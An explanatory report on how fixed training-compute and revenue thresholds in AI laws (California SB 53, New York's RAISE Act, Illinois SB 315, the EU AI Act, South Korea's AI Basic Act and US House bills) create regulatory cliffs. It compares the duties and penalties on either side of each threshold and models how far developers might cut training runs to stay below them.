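# Regulatory Cliffs from Compute and Revenue Thresholds in AI Law

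## What a regulatory cliff is and why AI laws use fixed thresholds

Several laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on a developer when the computation used to train a model, or the developer's annual revenue, passes a fixed threshold. A developer that passes the threshold by any amount takes on the full set of duties at once. This jump in duties and costs is a regulatory cliff. Such cliffs are common in tax and labour law but new in AI law. A US executive order set a threshold on training computation in October 2023, and California enacted the best-known current example, SB 53, in September 2025.

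Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion plans its largest training run so far, at 1.05 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 (September 2025) defines a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model". A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer must therefore publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, release summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries about models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it stops at 0.95 × 10^26 operations instead, and has no other frontier model, none of these requirements apply.

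The smaller run uses about a tenth less computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computing time for a 10^26 run costs roughly $70 million, excluding staff and using an optimistic assumption about rental rates, so the smaller run would cost about $7 million less. Nobody claims that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations, and the two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

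### Operations, kinks and bunching

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on the kind of number that computers use to represent decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People can easily confuse it with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

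This confusion also appears in legislative papers. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", although the bill correctly refers to total operations. Drafters should check the unit, because a limit on operations per second would regulate the speed of the hardware and ignore the length of the training run.

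SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original training run towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has to leave room for them. The law does not list inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task.

Economists call a cliff a notch, meaning that the total cost jumps at the threshold. They distinguish it from a kink, where costs start rising at a different rate but don't jump. For example, a law might impose $3 million in compliance costs, beyond what a developer would have spent on the same practices anyway, once a training run passes 10^26 operations. A developer 5% over the threshold would pay the whole $3 million, and could save all of it by using slightly less compute. If the law instead charged $30,000 for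 each percentage point above the threshold, a developer at twice the threshold would still pay $3 million, but one that was 5% over would pay $150,000 and have much less reason to cut compute.

If firms respond to a cliff, more firms or products should fall just below the threshold than would be expected without it. This excess is called bunching. A single model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 operations does not show bunching, since some models would land there anyway. Researchers have looked for bunching where firm sizes are well recorded, as in France, where extra labour rules begin at 50 employees.

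### Why legislators count compute

Legislators wanted to regulate the models most likely to acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and to do so early. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so training compute, which a developer can know in advance, serves as a substitute. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, were the first to set out the full case for using it.

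Their argument depends most on the link between compute and capability, which they admit is the most disputed part. Researchers have found "scaling laws", patterns in which a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and more people rely on them.

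The remaining features are mostly practical. A developer can easily calculate a run's compute as a single figure from the model's design and the amount of data. It has reason to do this before training starts, since a run of this size can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or its data. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold excludes startups and universities. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. A developer could more easily change a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much about the model.

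They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability over time. They conclude that a compute threshold should work as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Evaluations of those models' capabilities should then decide which safeguards they need. A cruder measure should trigger duties that are more provisional and cheaper to comply with.

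Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that measuring again after every fine-tuned version would be a burden. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. California and the EU's AI Act, by contrast, count later training too, and the Act's recitals mention fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The wider count makes it harder for developers to stay under the threshold by shifting work from pre-training to later stages. But it also makes the total less certain when the run begins, which weakens one of the reasons for choosing compute.

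### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 threshold began as an interim measure in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies must report on. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and the results of tests in which staff or outsiders tried to make the model misbehave. No model then in use reached 10^26 operations, and Heim and Koessler noted that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that did.

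President Trump revoked the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, a 2026 order on advanced AI, instead calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems qualify as covered frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revoked order's interim threshold remains in state law. California's definition of a frontier model repeats the order's phrase about "integer or floating-point operations" almost word for word.

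The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider may argue otherwise, and the European Commission may also designate models on other grounds. Heim and Koessler read the EU threshold as an attempt to catch models at the 2024 frontier, and the US order's threshold of 10^26 as aimed beyond it. By their account, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10^25 by July 2024, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, a pace that moves the frontier from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months.

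California first tried to combine compute with money in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for a 10^26 run, a developer would have reached the cost threshold only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and falling chip prices would have widened the gap between the two thresholds. The bill also imposed heavier duties than an initial filter can justify. Developers above the threshold would have needed the means to shut a model down completely, would have faced outside audits, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

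SB 53 followed in 2025 with lighter duties and, at first, only a compute threshold. In July the Assembly committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The compute threshold was already meant to spare them, because large training runs are expensive. But Heim and Koessler had pointed out that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed compute threshold covers poorer developers over time. A revenue threshold exempts these developers from the heavier duties even when they can afford enough chips to cross the compute threshold.

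By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold is therefore better understood as a concession than as an estimate of the size at which a company can meet the bill's requirements or its models become risky.

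The same round of changes made the revenue cliff less steep. The July proposal would have exempted developers below the revenue line from all of the bill's duties for large developers. The final law still requires developers below $500 million in revenue to report critical incidents and publish a short transparency report, which covers items such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A small company therefore takes on these lighter duties when it crosses 10^26 operations, and heavier ones if its revenue later passes $500 million. A company already above $500 million takes on both sets of duties when it crosses 10^26.

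California's legislature expected the thresholds to become outdated. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute for similar reasons. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power, so changing a threshold now requires new legislation.

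### Planning around the number

The objection to all these thresholds is that firms may plan around the number instead of safety. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", which could lead companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid crossing $500 million in revenue. It does not name the observers or identify a company that has done either.

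This worry predates the statute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that developers might "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". Under the rules of the time, a developer could keep the share of biological data in a model low enough to avoid the stricter 10^23 limit, or could limit training compute and recover the lost performance through cleaner data or distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The mechanism is plausible, but the primer cites no recorded case of it. Cohere also develops models itself, so it has an interest in how regulators define them.

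It also shows a weakness in the claim that compute is hard to circumvent. That claim holds for a given architecture and algorithm, but developers can change both. It is strongest for large reductions, because a company that halves its training run to escape the law will probably end up with a weaker model, and the public loses little if the law doesn't cover it. The developer in the opening example, however, cuts its compute by only a tenth and avoids every duty that SB 53 would have imposed. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a threshold can miss dangerous small models, is a separate problem. It can arise even if no developer adjusts a training run because of the threshold, and a threshold can distort training decisions even if size is a good guide to danger.

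Defenders of thresholds answer by comparing them with the alternatives. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer shortly after the veto, argues that without some initial filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests, and most of the models tested would foreseeably pose no such risk. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, become known only after release. The article also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size. That is a good answer to fears of concealment, but a developer that stays under the threshold by stopping at 0.95 × 10^26 operations has obeyed the law and has nothing to conceal.

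The stronger argument for fixed thresholds is certainty. A company can work out whether a threshold will apply to it before it commits money, and most of the industry can easily see that it will not. Other regulators use fixed thresholds for the same reason. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But the more exact the threshold, the more safely a company can stay just below it. The AI Act gives up some of this certainty by letting the Commission designate models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a provider cannot be sure that a slightly smaller training run will avoid the heavier duties.

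## Finding which threshold triggers which duty

Five laws impose duties based on the compute used to train a model: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They set different compute thresholds and very different penalties. Duties under the state laws also depend on revenue. The table shows the law as of early December 2026, a few weeks before the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

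| Law | Threshold | When it applies | Duties just below | Duties just above | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Once the provider knows the model will pass the figure | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | The same, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
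| California SB 53, step 1 | More than 10^26 operations | From the start of training | None | Short transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | None for developers at or below $500 million | January 2026 |
| California SB 53, step 2 | Step 1, plus revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year's revenue | Step 1 duties | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
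| New York RAISE Act, step 1 | More than 10^26 operations | From the start of training | None | Short transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | None for developers at or below $500 million | January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, step 2 | Step 1, plus revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year's revenue | Step 1 duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
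| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year's revenue | No framework or audit | Incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement, framework, yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on the technology and its risks | When total training compute reaches the figure | General duties on AI businesses | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring, results sent to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order | January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year |

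### How the operations add up

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the state definitions that are easiest to follow. Its 10^26 threshold applies only to foundation models, which are models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A system built only to predict protein structures would therefore probably fall outside the law, however large it was. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) uses the same wording. Illinois uses the same figure, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

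New York, like California, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding good answers) along with the original training run, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and crosses the threshold. The developer must then publish a transparency report when it releases the updated version.

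The California and New York laws give no formula for counting training operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two for the AI Act. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It can also estimate the count from the model's design. For the most common architecture, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and another trillion tokens would take it past 10^26.

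The guidelines accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure. This is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but if a model is near it, two honest estimates of the same training run could fall on opposite sides. The guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A developer in New York or California could argue that generating such data with an existing model is inference and doesn't count. A regulator could reply that the data exist only for the training run. A drafter could avoid that argument by stating in the text whether this compute counts.

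The thresholds are also hard to apply to companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a startup takes an open model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as much compute. The result looks like a frontier model because the count includes the original training run. But New York defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used very little, so it seems not to be a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that only use, license, host or build applications on models developed by others.

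Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model becomes a provider of such a model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the startup's model, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies a very large model could therefore face a limit twenty times lower because the original developer kept its compute secret.

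New York's definition also covers companies that have only started training, so a company that begins a run it intends to take to 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A small company has few immediate duties, because the transparency report is due only on release. But a company with revenue above $500 million may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the safer course is to file before training begins.

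Because the law refers to intention, the company's own plans are important evidence. If it planned 2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9 × 10^25 because the results were poor, it is presumably no longer a frontier developer, but the law has no rule for abandoned runs. Splitting a run between two companies may not avoid the threshold, since New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

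### Two steps in California and New York

Passing 10^26 operations triggers the lighter duties, which are a short transparency report, incident reports, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The New York text allows the developer to include the transparency report in a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a new model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

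A developer that also passes $500 million in revenue takes on most of the compliance work, chiefly publishing a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In New York, it must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless it and the state agree on another schedule.

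The penalties begin at the revenue threshold of $500 million. New York's penalty clause applies where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and California's has the same limit. A company with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report a critical incident, but these clauses set no fine for failing to report it. The compute threshold is therefore a smaller cliff for that company than for one already above $500 million, which risks the fines as soon as it passes 10^26.

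Both laws count the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates over the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer would therefore count the retailer's sales, but not if the retailer held only a minority stake without control. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, possibly before it has finalized its 2026 accounts. The New York text gives it no extra time to prepare a framework.

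New York moved to this arrangement in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

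New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, against 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their main owners, and renew it at least every two years. They share the cost of the new state office that administers the law. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the duties above the threshold can grow without a new statute.

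The amendment also contains a drafting slip in its daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement. The penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model", a term the law never defines. The office could reasonably argue that the legislature meant a large frontier developer's model, but a company facing the fine could dispute that reading.

New York's law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in New York. To avoid the law, the company would have to keep the model out of the state altogether, which few companies with a general-purpose product are likely to do. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

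### Illinois adds an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act closely follows the other two states' laws, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that only Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. California's legislature had removed audits, one of the heavier duties, from SB 53 before passing it, and Illinois restored them at the same thresholds.

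In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, lists incident reporting among the duties that start in 2027. A developer above both thresholds will probably already have a framework by 2028, because California and New York require one, so the audit will be the main addition.

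It is less clear how the Illinois Act applies to smaller frontier developers. McDermott describes the Act as applying to large frontier developers, but the Act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "frontier developer". A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may therefore still have reporting duties, even if its revenue is below $500 million.

### The EU's lower figure

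Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, whatever the provider's revenue. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before starting a large pre-training run, so a provider planning a large enough run may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

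A provider whose model is just below 10^25 FLOP still has duties under Article 53, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to produce text, speech, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

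The increase in duties is larger for open-source models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies unless the model is classified as a systemic risk. If it is, the provider must prepare both and also takes on the Article 55 duties.

The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which for a company with $2 billion in turnover would be $60 million, sixty times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than the fine.

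### South Korea's extra conditions

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large systems throughout their life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Article 32 covers systems at or above the threshold, while the European and American laws cover only models that exceed theirs. This difference will rarely matter in practice, but translations can easily miss it.

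The duties apply only if a model reaches 10^26 and also meets the decree's conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different duties. The government can revise a decree without returning to the National Assembly, so anyone relying on the figure should check the current Korean text.

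The penalty is small. A business that breaches Article 32 first receives an order to correct the problem, and it can be fined up to 30 million won only if it ignores that order. The science ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. Even a developer that cared only about the fine would have little reason to change a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

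South Korea requires foreign AI businesses without an address there to appoint a local representative if they pass any one of several limits, including total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or AI service revenue of 10 billion won. This duty doesn't depend on training compute.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law uses these thresholds yet. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It starts from the same 10^26 operations as the state laws and adds two tiers that depend on both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

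| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, risk reports, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed verification organisation |

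Under the bill, a developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. The tests apply on the first day of each month and use the combined figures of the developer and its affiliates. A company that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days to produce its framework and arrange an audit.

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verification organisation judges whether that framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. The organisation bases its judgement on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and must report at least every six months. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit, but should not pass the review.

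Unlike the California and New York laws, the bill would expose small frontier developers to fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would apply to all frontier developers regardless of revenue, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Passing 10^26 operations would therefore have more serious consequences for small companies under the bill than under the state laws.

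Some of the bill's definitions need fixing. It describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly, along with the parent's revenue and spending. The bill also drops New York's reference to the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which makes it less clear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model is a frontier developer. It also cites its thresholds by lettered subsection, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs.

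The bill's text is likely to change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. By December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was citing a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

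The rewrite would also change what happens to the state thresholds. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, state laws that protect the public more strongly would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

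Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sets its training threshold in dollars instead of operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down. The bill was before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Because the bill counts only revenue from the system, a company with large sales elsewhere could be exempt.

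In a July 2025 policy paper proposing a transparency law, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also suggested financial thresholds. The possible cut-offs were about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The paper did not include bill text.

### Three developers under each law

Three hypothetical companies offer their models in all of these places. Each has trained only one large model, and the revenue figures cover the previous calendar year and include affiliates' revenue.

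| Law | Company A: 9 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion | Company B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million | Company C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | All duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not covered | Lighter duties | All duties |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Not covered | No framework or audit | All duties, with framework and audit from 2028 |
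| South Korea, safety duties | Not covered | Covered if the extra conditions apply | Covered if the extra conditions apply |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Not covered | Frontier developer; large if it also passes both financial tests | Frontier developer; large if it has spent $1 billion |

Company A has the highest revenue and the fewest duties. In the United States, adding about 11% to its training compute would bring it to 10^26 and trigger every duty in California and New York at once. In the EU, its training compute is already nine times the threshold, so cutting the run by a tenth would not change its duties there.

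Company B has one-fortieth of Company A's revenue but the same systemic-risk duties in the EU. Its maximum fine would also be a much larger share of its revenue. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and €15 million is about a third of Company B's annual revenue. In California, Company B mainly has to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents.

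Company C is a large frontier developer in all three states. If its revenue fell to $490 million in one calendar year, it would return to the lighter duties in California and New York the following January, with the same model still in use.

The FRONTIER Act could reverse the order of Companies B and C. Company B would be a large frontier developer if its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million and investors had given it $1 billion to spend on AI development. Company C would stay in the lowest tier if it had spent only $800 million. Most of the spending would have to go to staff, experiments and other models, because a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price.

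## Calculating how far a cliff can move a training decision

Company A, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, must decide how large to make its next training run. If it stays under 10^26 operations, it avoids the compliance cost but ends up with a weaker model. Economists analyze such choices with a notch model, which compares a firm's profit on either side of a cliff. The notch model is too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but it gives a rough idea of how large the compliance cost must be to make staying under the threshold more profitable.

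### The notch model

We assume that each doubling of training compute adds the same amount to what the finished AI model is worth to its developer. This is a simple way to express diminishing returns, since each doubling takes twice as many extra operations as the one before. A developer that uses compute C gains v·ln(C), where ln is the natural logarithm and v is a sum of money that reflects how much the developer benefits from a more capable model. It pays a price p for each operation, so its profit is v·ln(C) − pC.

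One more operation adds v/C to the run's value and p to its cost. The developer keeps adding compute until these are equal, so it plans a run of size C* = v/p. If v is $200 million and 10^26 operations cost $100 million, it plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose a law adds a compliance cost F to any run above a threshold T, and the developer had planned to exceed T. It can carry out its plan and pay F, or stop at exactly T and avoid F. A run between T and the planned size would trigger the same F and earn less than the original plan, so the developer has no reason to choose one.

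By stopping at T, the developer gives up v·ln(C*/T) in value and saves p(C* − T) in computing costs. Let x stand for C*/T, the planned size as a multiple of the threshold. Since v equals pC*, which is the same as pTx, the loss left after subtracting the saving is:

Loss from stopping = pT(x ln x − x + 1)

The developer stops at the threshold if this loss is smaller than F. The term pT is the cost of a run that ends exactly at the threshold. The table gives the loss for several planned run sizes, using an illustrative price of $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations.

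| Planned compute | Value given up | Computing cost saved | Loss from stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | $5.1 million | $5 million | $0.12 million |
| 1.25 × 10^26 | $27.9 million | $25 million | $2.9 million |
| 1.48 × 10^26 | $58 million | $48 million | $10 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $139 million | $100 million | $39 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $805 million | $400 million | $405 million |
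| 10 × 10^26 | $2.3 billion | $900 million | $1.4 billion |

With an illustrative compliance cost F of $10 million, developers planning to use between the threshold and about 1.48 × 10^26 operations would stop at the threshold. A developer planning twice the threshold would stop there only if F reached about $39 million, and one planning ten times the threshold only if F reached about $1.4 billion.

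A developer loses little by cutting a planned run that is just over the threshold, because the last operations are worth barely more than they cost. Cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations loses $5.1 million in value but saves $5 million on chips, so a compliance cost of $130,000 would be enough to make the cut worthwhile. For plans close to the threshold, the net loss is roughly pT/2 times the square of the proportional excess, so doubling the excess quadruples the loss. The more important consequence for a drafter is that halving the compliance cost narrows the affected range by only about 30%.

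Developers will probably leave a safety margin, which makes stopping more expensive. If the developer that planned 1.05 × 10^26 stops at 0.95 × 10^26 instead of exactly at the threshold, its loss rises from about $120,000 to about $510,000.

A run at a threshold of 10^25 costs a tenth as much, or $10 million at the same illustrative price. A compliance cost of $10 million would then equal the cost of the run, and the affected range extends to about 2.7 × 10^25. The same compliance cost therefore creates a stronger incentive at a lower threshold, in the sense that developers would cut a larger share of their planned compute. But any particular large developer has less incentive to stop at the lower threshold. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 would give up about $409 million by stopping at 10^25, compared with $39 million by stopping at 10^26.

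### The cost of a run at each threshold

The illustrative price is close to one recent estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time at about $2 an hour. It also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the cost was about $98 million per 10^26 operations. Both estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

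Another method estimates the cost of a training run from the hardware. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides a run's operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rental price. It uses a top chip speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, and takes a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. The cost falls to about $120 million at 35% and $1.50, and rises to about $560 million at 15% and $3.

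Nearly all of the gap between $98 million and $225 million comes from the share of their top speed at which the chips run. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 imply that the chips ran at about 57% of the speed in Denain and Wu's formula. Denain and Wu were studying two Chinese companies and assumed a chip with slower memory and connections than the H100, so their inputs may overstate the cost for an American developer. They also assume much lower efficiency for reinforcement learning, which makes each operation in that stage more expensive, although the statutes count all operations equally.

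Older estimates of the cost of reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations are higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. If GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as outside estimates suggest, 10^25 operations cost roughly $19 million by the first method and $38 million by the second. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise estimates that a run at the threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros". At Grok 4's price per operation, the same run would cost about $10 million.

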